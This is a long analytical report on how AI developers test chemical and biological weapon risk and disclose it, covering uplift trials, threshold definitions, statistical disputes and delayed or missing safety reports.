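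This is one of the better reasons for withholding a result, since a list of the model's best ideas would itself be an information hazard. Publishing the verdict is still more useful than publishing nothing. But it differs from the third-party attestation that STREAM recommends, because OpenAI chose which sentences of the experts' report to quote. The verdict is also limited because the two testers deliberately used minimal prompts, which show what the model offers a casual user. A persistent specialist might get much more out of it.

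### Anthropic's reports on the Mythos models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Much of the new evidence on chemical and biological risks comes from an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 to work on a research problem for up to 16 hours. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. The exercise had two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare-earth elements, both presumably harmless stand-ins for more dangerous work. Graders scored the participants' reports on criteria that included whether the plans were feasible.

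The best report came from a team of bacteriophage experts, but no report produced with Mythos 5.2 or earlier models had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that the same reports would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2. For reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, they estimated 8.4 days without the model. If a working day is eight hours and the teams used all the time they had, Mythos 5.2 made the work about seven and a half times faster.

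Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. These are the opinions of people who had just used the model, and the 15 days are the graders' estimate. Both are weaker evidence than a direct comparison with people who did the task without AI.

Anthropic also reported that the model cited papers with only a shallow connection to the problem and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work. It concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging what was new or important. The teams had reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic thought might be due to its products and tools rather than the model. If so, the low feasibility scores may understate the model's ability, and it could do better with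 improved software.

Anthropic's system card for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, divides the rest of its ChemBio evidence into tests run with people and automated tests, and sorts the automated ones by whether they bear on CB-1 or CB-2. Both automated tests for CB-2 involve biological prediction or design. One uses RNA sequences, and the other concerns the outer shell of AAV, a virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapies.

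The same card is less clear about safeguards. In the summary, Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1. In the account of the evaluations, it says Mythos 5.1 has "no safeguards", and also mentions a separate "helpful-only" version that has none. These descriptions can't all be exact. To interpret a low biology score for Mythos 5.1, a reader needs to know whether the model could still refuse questions, and would have to check the section on that test.

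### Google's two documents

Google DeepMind says on its Frontier Safety page that it publishes the full results of its evaluations in separate safety reports and a summary in its model cards. This is convenient for customers who want only the main conclusion, but it makes Google harder to grade under STREAM, which gives credit only for what is in the model report. Graders have to decide whether the two documents count as one report.

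The separate report on Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, does explain how a test relates to a real danger, which STREAM considers essential. Google DeepMind says it looked for scenarios in which the model could meaningfully help someone planning severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. It used published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, and estimated the harm each scenario might cause. Google calls these estimates highly uncertain because there is little historical data, and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve most attention.

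Google's report is a year older than those on GPT-6.2 and Mythos 5.2, and covers a model that predates Gemini 4. A fair comparison would need an equivalent report on Gemini 4, so the table below omits Google.

### OpenAI and Anthropic side by side

The table is an informal reading, not a STREAM grade. It relies mostly on passages Turner and Mowshowitz quote from the two system cards. It lists things the companies disclosed, so a short entry is not evidence that a company left something out.

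| | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ChemBio tests | Tests for the High and Critical thresholds; Bio-Probe; EUREKA-Bench; simulated laboratory work; expert red-teaming | Exercise with bacteriophage and rare-earth scenarios; for Mythos 5.1, also automated tests for CB-1 and CB-2 |
| Sample items | Descriptions of the tasks | Descriptions of the scenarios and of typical errors |
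| Human baselines and other comparisons | Earlier OpenAI models | Graders' estimate of the time needed without the model; participants' opinions; Opus 5.5 |
| Uncertainty | Size of Bio-Probe (21 results) | Number of participants (16 per scenario) |
| Elicitation | Laboratory task: no guidance after the start. Red-teaming: short, open-ended prompts | 16-hour limit; problems with products and tools |
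| Safeguards off | Railfree variant for the red-teaming | Mythos has looser biological safeguards than Fable |
| Rule-out scores | None yet for the laboratory task | No report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but no score named that would have meant CB-2 |
| Outside testers | Sequitur Research, two pandemic experts, SecureBio | For Mythos 5.1, external evaluators, though Anthropic ran most tests itself |

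### Which gaps have closed

The clearest improvement is in the virology test that had hidden the difference between o3 and o1. In October 2026, OpenAI listed a "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting" test in its report on GPT-Rosalind-6, its model for life-science research. The name indicates that models now have to find all the correct answers, as SecureBio recommends. This small change removes a fault that outsiders had publicly described a year before. Their criticism may not have prompted the change, since SecureBio had published its recommendation well before the paper came out.

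Companies have also become more open about tests of models without safeguards, where refusals can't explain a weak result. The GPT-6.2 report states that the two pandemic experts used a railfree variant, and SecureBio also tested one and published its own account.

Reporting on elicitation has partly improved. Both companies describe some conditions of their longest tests, such as the time limit and the amount of guidance. They still do not give the full account that was missing in 2025, which would include the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing power. These details matter more in longer tests, because a model has more chances to go wrong over several weeks of simulated work than on a multiple-choice question.

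There is less sign of progress on publishing sample questions. Turner, who was looking for unfamiliar tests in the biology pages of the GPT-6.2 report, quotes good descriptions of four exercises but no question or answer from any of them. A sample Bio-Probe question would be easy to provide once one of the seven academics has published the result it asks the model to predict. The question would no longer be useful for testing, but it would show readers how much background the model receives and how hard the prediction is.

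OpenAI does report uncertainty for some results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for tests in which other AI models tried to make the model comply with harmful requests it had been trained to refuse, including biological ones. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that was not used in that training, so the results are not limited to attacks the model had already seen. These tests measure safeguards, but confidence intervals would also suit tests of biological knowledge.

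The September card also has a dated log of changes. Nineteen days after publication, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had configured the test wrongly. The error had nothing to do with weapons, but the log lets readers who relied on an earlier version find out that a number has changed. OpenAI also warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch. Readers following a trend are therefore better off taking both scores from the same report where possible.

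Comparing the companies has probably become harder. In 2025 all three used some form of the same virology test, though they ran and reported it differently. The most interesting results in the new reports come from exercises that only one company uses, so readers can't tell whether GPT-6.2 would have helped Anthropic's bacteriophage teams more or less than Mythos 5.2 did. One promising exception is predicting how changes to AAV's shell affect its ability to package genetic material. Anthropic lists a test of this for Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI lists one for GPT-Rosalind-6. The tests share a name but may not use the same data and scoring, which each report could clarify in a sentence.

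Anthropic's biological and chemical tests take up 16 pages of its card for Mythos 5.1, the same number as in its card for Opus 4. The Mythos 5.1 card has more than 200 pages, so a sample question would add very little to its length.

### Results without a threshold

OpenAI admits that, for the simulated laboratory task, it does "not yet have an indicative threshold for what would constitute concerning uplift". In 2025 the company mostly did not publish such thresholds, so telling readers when one is missing is an improvement. But readers still can't use the result to rule anything in or out. If a model completed 40% of the steps in a simulated experiment without help, that could be harmless or a serious warning, depending on which steps they were and how many of them a trained student could complete.

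There is a good argument for publishing the results of exploratory tests before setting a threshold. A company trying a new kind of test can't know in advance what a worrying score looks like, and if it had to set a threshold first, it might not publish the test at all. The first results also provide a baseline for later ones. The risk is that the company never sets a threshold, so scores could rise with each model without it ever having to act. A company could guard against this by stating, when it first publishes a test, the date or number of models by which it expects to set a threshold.

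Anthropic has a related problem with its expert exercise. Its CB-2 threshold describes what a model could do for people, but the exercise produces scores and estimates. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but asked "what kind of higher number" would have changed the decision. The estimated time saved had nearly doubled since Opus 5.5, while the highest feasibility score was still 3 out of 10. Readers don't know whether Anthropic would have decided differently if the score had been 5 out of 10, if the estimated time saved had been 30 working days, or only if both had risen.

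## Whether published results support the risk verdicts

At every threshold, a company has to use judgement to get from the test score to the risk verdict, as Anthropic does with CB-2. Readers can check that judgement only if the company explains it.

### How companies word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of biological and chemical capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means the help must go beyond what the person could have got from the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could be connected to equipment and produce a biological threat from start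 to finish without human intervention.

OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases a model rated High. If a model is rated Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The wording may soon change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. The immediate concern was hacking, and OpenAI's November report on GPT-6.2 still used High and Critical for biology.

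Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is close to OpenAI's High threshold. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, changed in May 2026. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The older version was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The newer one requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. This looks harder to reach, since a model could help an expert team a good deal without replacing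 its best specialist, though ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Findings of "not CB-2" from before and after the change therefore don't mean quite the same thing.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis published by the research group Epoch AI, considered DeepMind's first level for this field roughly equivalent to OpenAI's High threshold and to Anthropic's threshold at the time. All three thresholds concerned meaningful help to people with few resources and a moderate scientific background.

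Words like "meaningful" and "significantly" are vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that a High rating could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them, a 10,000-fold difference. Two people could therefore agree on what the evidence shows and still rate the model differently.

### From a score to a verdict

Suppose a model beats expert virologists on a troubleshooting quiz. To conclude that the model is High, the company must also believe that a novice asking clumsier questions than the quiz's could get equally good advice, that the novice could carry out that advice by hand with equipment they can get, and that enough novices would succeed with the model but fail without it. The quiz score is not direct evidence for any of these claims. If the company instead concludes that the model is below High, it needs a reason to think at least one of them is false.

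Low scores are easier to interpret, provided the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

OpenAI's definition measures uplift against the tools of 2021, so a fair comparison requires a control group with no AI help. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so a control group that uses them already has some of the help OpenAI means to count. A study that ignores this will underestimate uplift as OpenAI defines it.

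OpenAI says in a footnote to its framework that it prioritizes biological tests, because biological threats could be more severe, and uses them as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. Its verdict on chemical weapons can therefore depend mostly on biological tests. That may be a sensible use of limited time, but it gives readers who are mainly worried about chemical weapons much less to check.

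People make the final decision. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, senior leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the process. Outsiders have no formula they could apply to the published scores to reach the same decision.

### What critics found in the 2025 reports

In spring 2025 companies rarely explained why strong scores were compatible with low risk, and critics complained about it at the time. OpenAI did not rate o3 as High, the rating for models that could meaningfully help novices, but said its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. It reported results for four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It described one as close to saturation, and o3 matched or beat experts on the other three. Most readers would take such results as a warning, and OpenAI didn't explain why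 it interpreted them differently.

Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the most difficult stages, and published six multiple-choice results. It's hard to see how multiple-choice scores could establish whether the model helps people through those stages.

Anthropic published more numbers, including thresholds for many individual tests, but mostly didn't explain what the numbers meant. It released Claude Sonnet 4 with weaker protections than Claude Opus 4 and repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable, but the weaker of two models can still be dangerous. Anthropic had said when reporting on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that the LAB-Bench test was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In the Claude 4 report, it described the new models as below that test's threshold and didn't mention the earlier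 remark.

Companies could reasonably argue that a high score is poor evidence of danger, because answering quiz questions is very different from helping a beginner in a laboratory. They would then need other evidence that the model is safe, and the reports in 2025 contained little of it.

Ho and Berg classified the biological tests that AI companies reported. They counted only closed questions with automatic marking as benchmarks, and treated the four LAB-Bench sections that Anthropic used as one test. By this count, four of the ten biological evaluations in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 were benchmarks, and three of the others were uplift trials or red-teaming. Benchmarks made up two of the four evaluations in OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini and four of the five in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta reported testing its Llama 4 models but gave almost no details, and Ho and Berg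 found no published biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

The public benchmarks let readers look at sample questions and compare models. But while models mostly scored below experts in early 2023, two years later they were close to the maximum on nearly all of these benchmarks. The exception was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, on which expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities and the best model, o3, scored 43.8%. Anthropic had called this test saturated because models had overtaken the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since a model scoring 44% still has plenty of room to improve.

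Even a perfect score may not show that a model adds much risk. One part of LAB-Bench asks models to find errors that the test's designers planted in published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg point out that a person with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol. They conclude that a poor benchmark result is a good sign that a model poses little extra risk, but that a good result is highly ambiguous. If they're right, companies could use benchmarks to justify a reassuring verdict only while their models were weak.

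The private tests might have filled the gap, but companies said so little about them that readers couldn't tell what they measured. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is necessary but doubt that it explains every omission, because the reports also left out harmless details such as the range of possible scores. They found no clear risk threshold for any single test from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

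Ho and Berg nevertheless largely agreed with Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had released the model under AI Safety Level 3, its name at the time for a stronger set of protections, as a precaution, without finding that the model had crossed the threshold. Ho and Berg thought the evidence fell well short of either showing or ruling out that amateurs could make a weapon with a model's help.

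### Precautionary verdicts

OpenAI soon took a similar approach. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected some of o3's successors to reach High. The following month, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High. It now rates both GPT-6.2 models as High. Anthropic judges that its strongest models have reached CB-1.

A company that adopts safeguards because it can't rule out a danger needs much less evidence than one that declares a model safe. Ambiguous benchmark scores are a good reason for precaution, which answers much of the criticism about the lower thresholds. The safeguards burden legitimate users, though, so they have some reason to ask for better evidence too.

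The criticism still applies to the higher thresholds, where companies are again reporting that models fall short. An article on gentic.news argues that the lack of good measurements creates a bias towards "not crossed", and suggests intermediate warning levels that would require some action before a model reaches CB-2. It also notes that Anthropic added safeguards against both kinds of threat for an earlier pair of models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even though it had found only CB-1 capabilities. Such early action reduces the harm a wrong verdict could do without making the verdict easier to check.

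Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's risk verdicts on its models as a matter of "vibes". In his account, the company gathers a lot of data, sees that the new model is moderately better, and decides whether that is enough to cross a line. He thinks the decisions are usually good, but he worries that capabilities rise a little with each release, and he is not convinced that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic conceded something similar about a different threshold, for AI research, saying that ruling it out with confidence required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

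If a threshold is defined by how much a model helps people, the best way to test whether the model crosses it is to give the model to some people and not others, then compare their results. Adding more benchmark questions won't measure that difference.

### Three human uplift studies

Some studies compare people who have only the internet with people who have the internet and AI. OpenAI published an early one in January 2024, as a step towards an early-warning system. Anthropic ran one for Claude Opus 4, which was released in May 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by an independent group (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), reports the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory.

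| | OpenAI, January 2024 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Hong and colleagues, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Written answers to research questions | A written plan | Laboratory work over eight weeks |
| Participants | 50 biology experts and 50 students | Small groups of about ten | 153 novices |
| AI model | GPT-4 | Claude Opus 4 | Models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
| Main result | Accuracy up by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students | Average score of 25% without the model and 63% with it | 6.6% finished the core tasks without AI and 5.2% with it |
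| Published detail | Group sizes, average gains and statistical method | Average scores and uplift thresholds, but no marking scheme | Counts for each group, success criteria and a registered analysis plan |

### The dispute over OpenAI's study

None of the gains in OpenAI's test of GPT-4 was statistically significant, so OpenAI concluded that the model gave at most a mild uplift. The debate that followed was about how OpenAI had reached that conclusion.

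A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A study that measures many things is more likely to get such a result by luck. With ten independent measurements and no real effect, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the 5% by the number of measurements, so each of the ten has to meet a threshold of 0.5%. OpenAI applied a correction of this kind and acknowledged that the experts' gain in overall accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that outcome.

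The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the correction was too strict and the results more worrying than OpenAI suggested. He has a good case, because the correction protects against false alarms but also makes a real effect easier to miss, and in a safety test a missed danger is usually the worse error. In OpenAI's defense, anyone who looks at enough outcomes will find one that seems alarming. OpenAI could have reduced this disagreement by naming one main outcome in advance.

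Readers could debate this because OpenAI had disclosed the correction and its effect, but they would have needed the participants' individual scores to redo the analysis with a milder correction. Statistical significance was arguably the wrong test anyway. A gain of 0.88 points could be real but too small to matter. With only about 25 experts in each group, it could also be important and still fail the test.

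### Anthropic's fivefold threshold

Anthropic reported uplift as the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. It considered an uplift of 5 a sign of significant additional risk and an uplift of 2.8 or less acceptable.

A ratio by itself can describe very different situations:

0.5% ÷ 0.1% = 5

100% ÷ 20% = 5

If these percentages are success rates and 1,000 people try, five succeed instead of one in the first case, an increase of four people. In the second, all 1,000 succeed instead of 200, an increase of 800.

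Ratios can still be useful because, if the number of attempts and the harm from each success stay the same, five times as many successes mean five times the expected harm, whatever the starting point. But a government deciding how much to spend on defences also needs to know how much harm that is, so a company should publish the control group's result alongside the ratio.

Uplift ratios also have a ceiling. Nobody can score more than 100%, so the largest possible ratio is 100% divided by the control group's score. If the control group scores above 20%, a fivefold uplift is impossible.

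Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold rise over the control group's score. The control group scored 25%, so reaching the threshold would have needed a score of 125%. If 100% was the maximum, even a model that helped every participant to write a perfect plan could only have raised the score fourfold. Ho and Berg noticed this problem and allowed that the threshold could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic hadn't stated the range. Anthropic also gave the threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which Ho and Berg tentatively read as the gain divided by the score with the model. On that reading, a score of 100% would give (100 − 25) ÷ 100, or 0.75, which is still too low.

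The lower threshold, an uplift of 2.8, was reachable with a score of 70%. Participants with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of about 2.5. But the ratio is very sensitive to the control score. If the control group had averaged 22% rather than 25%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of almost 2.9. With so few participants, one person's poor performance could easily account for a three-point difference. Anthropic gave the control score as 25% plus or minus 13 points, so it was right not to treat the result as ruling out the danger.

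The gain looks quite different when expressed in other ways. The group with the model scored 38 points more than the control group, about half of the 75 points the control group missed. Medical researchers often compare odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the scores were success rates, the odds would rise slightly more than fivefold, from 0.33 to 1.70. The scores were average marks, so this calculation isn't a finding about Claude Opus 4, but it shows that whether a gain counts as "fivefold" can depend on the measure a company uses.

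Outsiders can do all of this arithmetic from a few published numbers, but they can't do much to check the marks themselves because Anthropic didn't publish the marking scheme. A plan that scores 63% might be about two-thirds of the way to working, or it might contain one mistake that makes it useless. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift on the test translated into real-world uplift.

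### The independent laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues tested hands-on laboratory work, which the written studies had left out. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants with very little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks, from basic pipetting to producing a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. For the control group, the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, which made its conditions closer to OpenAI's 2021 baseline than ordinary internet use would have been.

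The main outcome, which the researchers registered before the trial began, was finishing three core tasks. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%). That gives an uplift of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

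A fivefold uplift is well outside that range. It would have meant a success rate of about 33%, with 25 people succeeding instead of four. The trial is therefore good evidence against an effect as large as Anthropic's threshold for these models and tasks.

The trial is much weaker evidence against a smaller effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were far harder for novices than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the trial that AI doesn't help novices.

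The results showed signs of a modest benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis that pooled the tasks, AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.4, but the range, from 0.74 to 2.62, included 1, which would mean no effect.

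A sceptic could dispute some of this. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people finished. The difference in the cell-growing task fell just short of significance (P = 0.059) and reached it only when they excluded people who had missed too many sessions (P = 0.025). Both tests were one-sided, so they could detect only a benefit from AI, and two-sided tests would roughly double the P values. Correcting for the four individual tasks would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, which neither result meets. The argument over OpenAI's study is much the same, but Hong and colleagues published the counts, so readers can run the tests themselves.

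The trial also helps explain why benchmark scores are a poor guide to uplift. The models could give participants step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments to choose, and a beginner couldn't tell that the answers were wrong. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

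Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which makes real work look easier than it is. But they had only four hours of training with AI, and someone more determined or practised might have got more out of it. The models had no safety classifiers, but they weren't equivalent to a railfree variant like the one SecureBio used to test GPT-6.2 Astra, because a model without classifiers may still refuse some questions.

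The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, helped pay for the trial. It had one seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance and published the counts, so readers don't have to trust the funders.

Delay is a harder problem. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February, too late to inform decisions about releasing any of the models tested. Ho and Berg had suggested running such studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every model. Even that may be too slow, since OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, leaving participants about two weeks to use it.

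## Models released with late, thin or no results

Companies can also publish their own evidence too late. On March 25, 2025, Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing any results from dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI and xAI released models that year without a report, or published one weeks later. Critics accused all three of falling short of their promises. Much of the argument was about what counts as a "release", a "new model" or a "frontier model".

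### Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), Google's launch post, described Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental as the company's most intelligent model yet. The newsletter Transformer called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and pointed out that the announcement didn't mention safety.

Google pledged in 2023 to report on significant new models. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at the Seoul summit in 2024. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that the first pledge almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. On April 2 a Google spokesperson told them that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not say whether Google had submitted the model to the British or American government institutes for testing, although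 the company had agreed at Seoul to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in its risk assessments.

Google said the release was experimental, a way to gather feedback and improve the model before its full launch. According to *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, Tulsee Doshi of Google said that the company had already done safety tests and red-teaming, and would publish the model card when the model became generally available. But Gemini 2.0 Flash was already generally available without a card, and Google's most recent card, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, was more than a year old.

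Google published the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on April 16, 22 days after the launch, when it was calling the model a "preview". In the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a technical report after general availability and separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager". Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

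Bankston thought that Google had either not finished its safety tests or was withholding the results until the full release. Unfinished tests would be much worse, because the public would have been using a model whose dangers Google had not fully measured. Google's statements about testing before release fit the second explanation better, but outsiders couldn't check them.

Google had updated the card by its developer conference in May. A fuller account with biological results was public by June 13 at the latest, when Ho and Berg published their count of the tests in it. Readers therefore waited three to twelve weeks for those results.

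The experimental label is a fair reason for a short report, because a model may change before its final version and a company that had to write 200 pages before every trial would run fewer trials. But the risk of misuse depends on what a model can do and who can use it, whatever the company calls it. People could use the preview through two of Google's online products, and Google was also offering it widely to American college students. The case for a short report would have been much stronger if the trial had been limited to a few hundred vetted testers. Google could also have published the results it already had and marked them as provisional.

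Google could also put off a report for as long as it labelled a model experimental, because it publishes technical reports only for models it considers past that stage (Gülen, 2025, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*). It delayed access in at least one case. In May it said it was taking extra time for safety tests of Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Deep Think was "defining the frontier". It had made similar claims for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March.

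Google also said it would publish a full safety report "once per model family", which raised the question of what counts as a new model. Bankston worried that versions adapted for particular uses, such as coding or cybersecurity, would get no results of their own, even though they can behave very differently from the original. A version adapted for biology is the obvious example for ChemBio risk. OpenAI covered its life-science model, GPT-Rosalind-6, in an addendum instead of writing a whole new report.

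### OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and deep research

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, and said it would not publish a system card because the model was "not a frontier model". TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes two critics. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project argued that the model's improved performance made a report more important. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, observed that reports were voluntary, so companies could decide whether and when to publish them.

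OpenAI's reason was that its reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. These models included o3 and o4-mini, which it released with a report later the same week. The argument is reasonable if the stronger model is also stronger in biology. If o3 knows more about virology than GPT-4.1 and is below the threshold for dangerous capability, GPT-4.1 should be below it too.

But readers couldn't make that comparison without biology scores for GPT-4.1, and the gains OpenAI advertised were mainly in programming. OpenAI also considered o3 to be "on the cusp" of High, so the comparison offered limited reassurance. Kahn and Nolan noted that OpenAI had promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks below OpenAI's thresholds. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed those thresholds, though a few scores from the tests OpenAI was already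 running on o3 would have helped.

The 2023 pledge may not have covered GPT-4.1, because the model was not the most powerful on the market. Critics had a stronger case that OpenAI had departed from its own practice. Before an international summit in 2023, the company had called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability.

Two other OpenAI disputes were about the timing of a report and the model version tested. Earlier in 2025, the company launched deep research, a research tool, weeks before publishing its system card. In December 2024, it published a safety report on time, but the benchmark results were for a different version of the model than the one it released. The second problem may be harder for readers to notice because the report looks complete.

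### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no report at all. It had not joined the 2023 pledge but had signed the Seoul commitments. It did not respond when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a system card existed.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's release "reckless". Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reports a similar complaint from Boaz Barak of OpenAI. Both worked for competitors that stood to gain from xAI's embarrassment, but anyone could confirm that xAI had published no test results.

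Only Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, defended the company. He said that it had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but gave no results. He also did not say which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, or whether the results called for more safeguards, all of which Marks wanted to know.

Google and OpenAI argued that their models fell outside the usual practice, but xAI did not. Its *Grok 4 Model Card*, dated August 20, 2025, says that xAI's models "push the frontier of AI capabilities". The dispute was about whether an adviser's word that tests had taken place was enough without the results.

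The August card was xAI's first for any model, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (ailabwatch). The card gave scores on four tests of biological and chemical knowledge but did not rate the model's risk. For one of them, SecureBio's virology test, xAI used only the text questions, so its score is not directly comparable with those of companies that also used the questions with images.

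### Which companies publish results

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, regularly compares what companies disclose. The table shows what each company had published about ChemBio tests of the model named, according to the institute's November 2025 comparison and its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The 2026 index came out in July and uses evidence up to June 3.

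| Developer | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: tests compared with its thresholds | Claude Opus 4.7: tests and a verdict |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: tests and a verdict | GPT-5.5: tests and a verdict |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tests and a verdict | Gemini 3.1 Pro: tests and a verdict |
| Meta | Llama 4: mention of tests, no details | Muse Spark: tests and a verdict |
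| xAI | Grok 4: scores, no verdict | Grok 4.1: scores, no verdict |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: no details | GLM-5: no details |
| DeepSeek | R1: nothing | V4: nothing |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: nothing | Qwen 3.5 Max: nothing |
| Mistral | Not covered | Mistral Large 3: nothing |

Meta's reporting changed the most, from a card for Llama 4 about as short as Google's six-page card to a report on Muse Spark with 19 pages on ChemBio alone. Such a short card was especially unhelpful for Llama 4 because Meta had released the model's weights. Meta found that Muse Spark without safeguards met the company's "high risk" threshold, and released the model after judging that the risk remaining with safeguards was "moderate or lower". It tested a version that does not refuse harmful requests, but ran the most sensitive tests on isolated computers without outside tools, and acknowledged that those results probably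 underestimated the model's abilities.

For Grok 4.1, xAI published scores, human baselines and comparisons with other models. The scores were broadly similar to Grok 4's. Readers could use these results to form their own view of the danger, but because xAI didn't assign the model a risk level, they could not tell what xAI had concluded from the scores or what higher scores would have changed.

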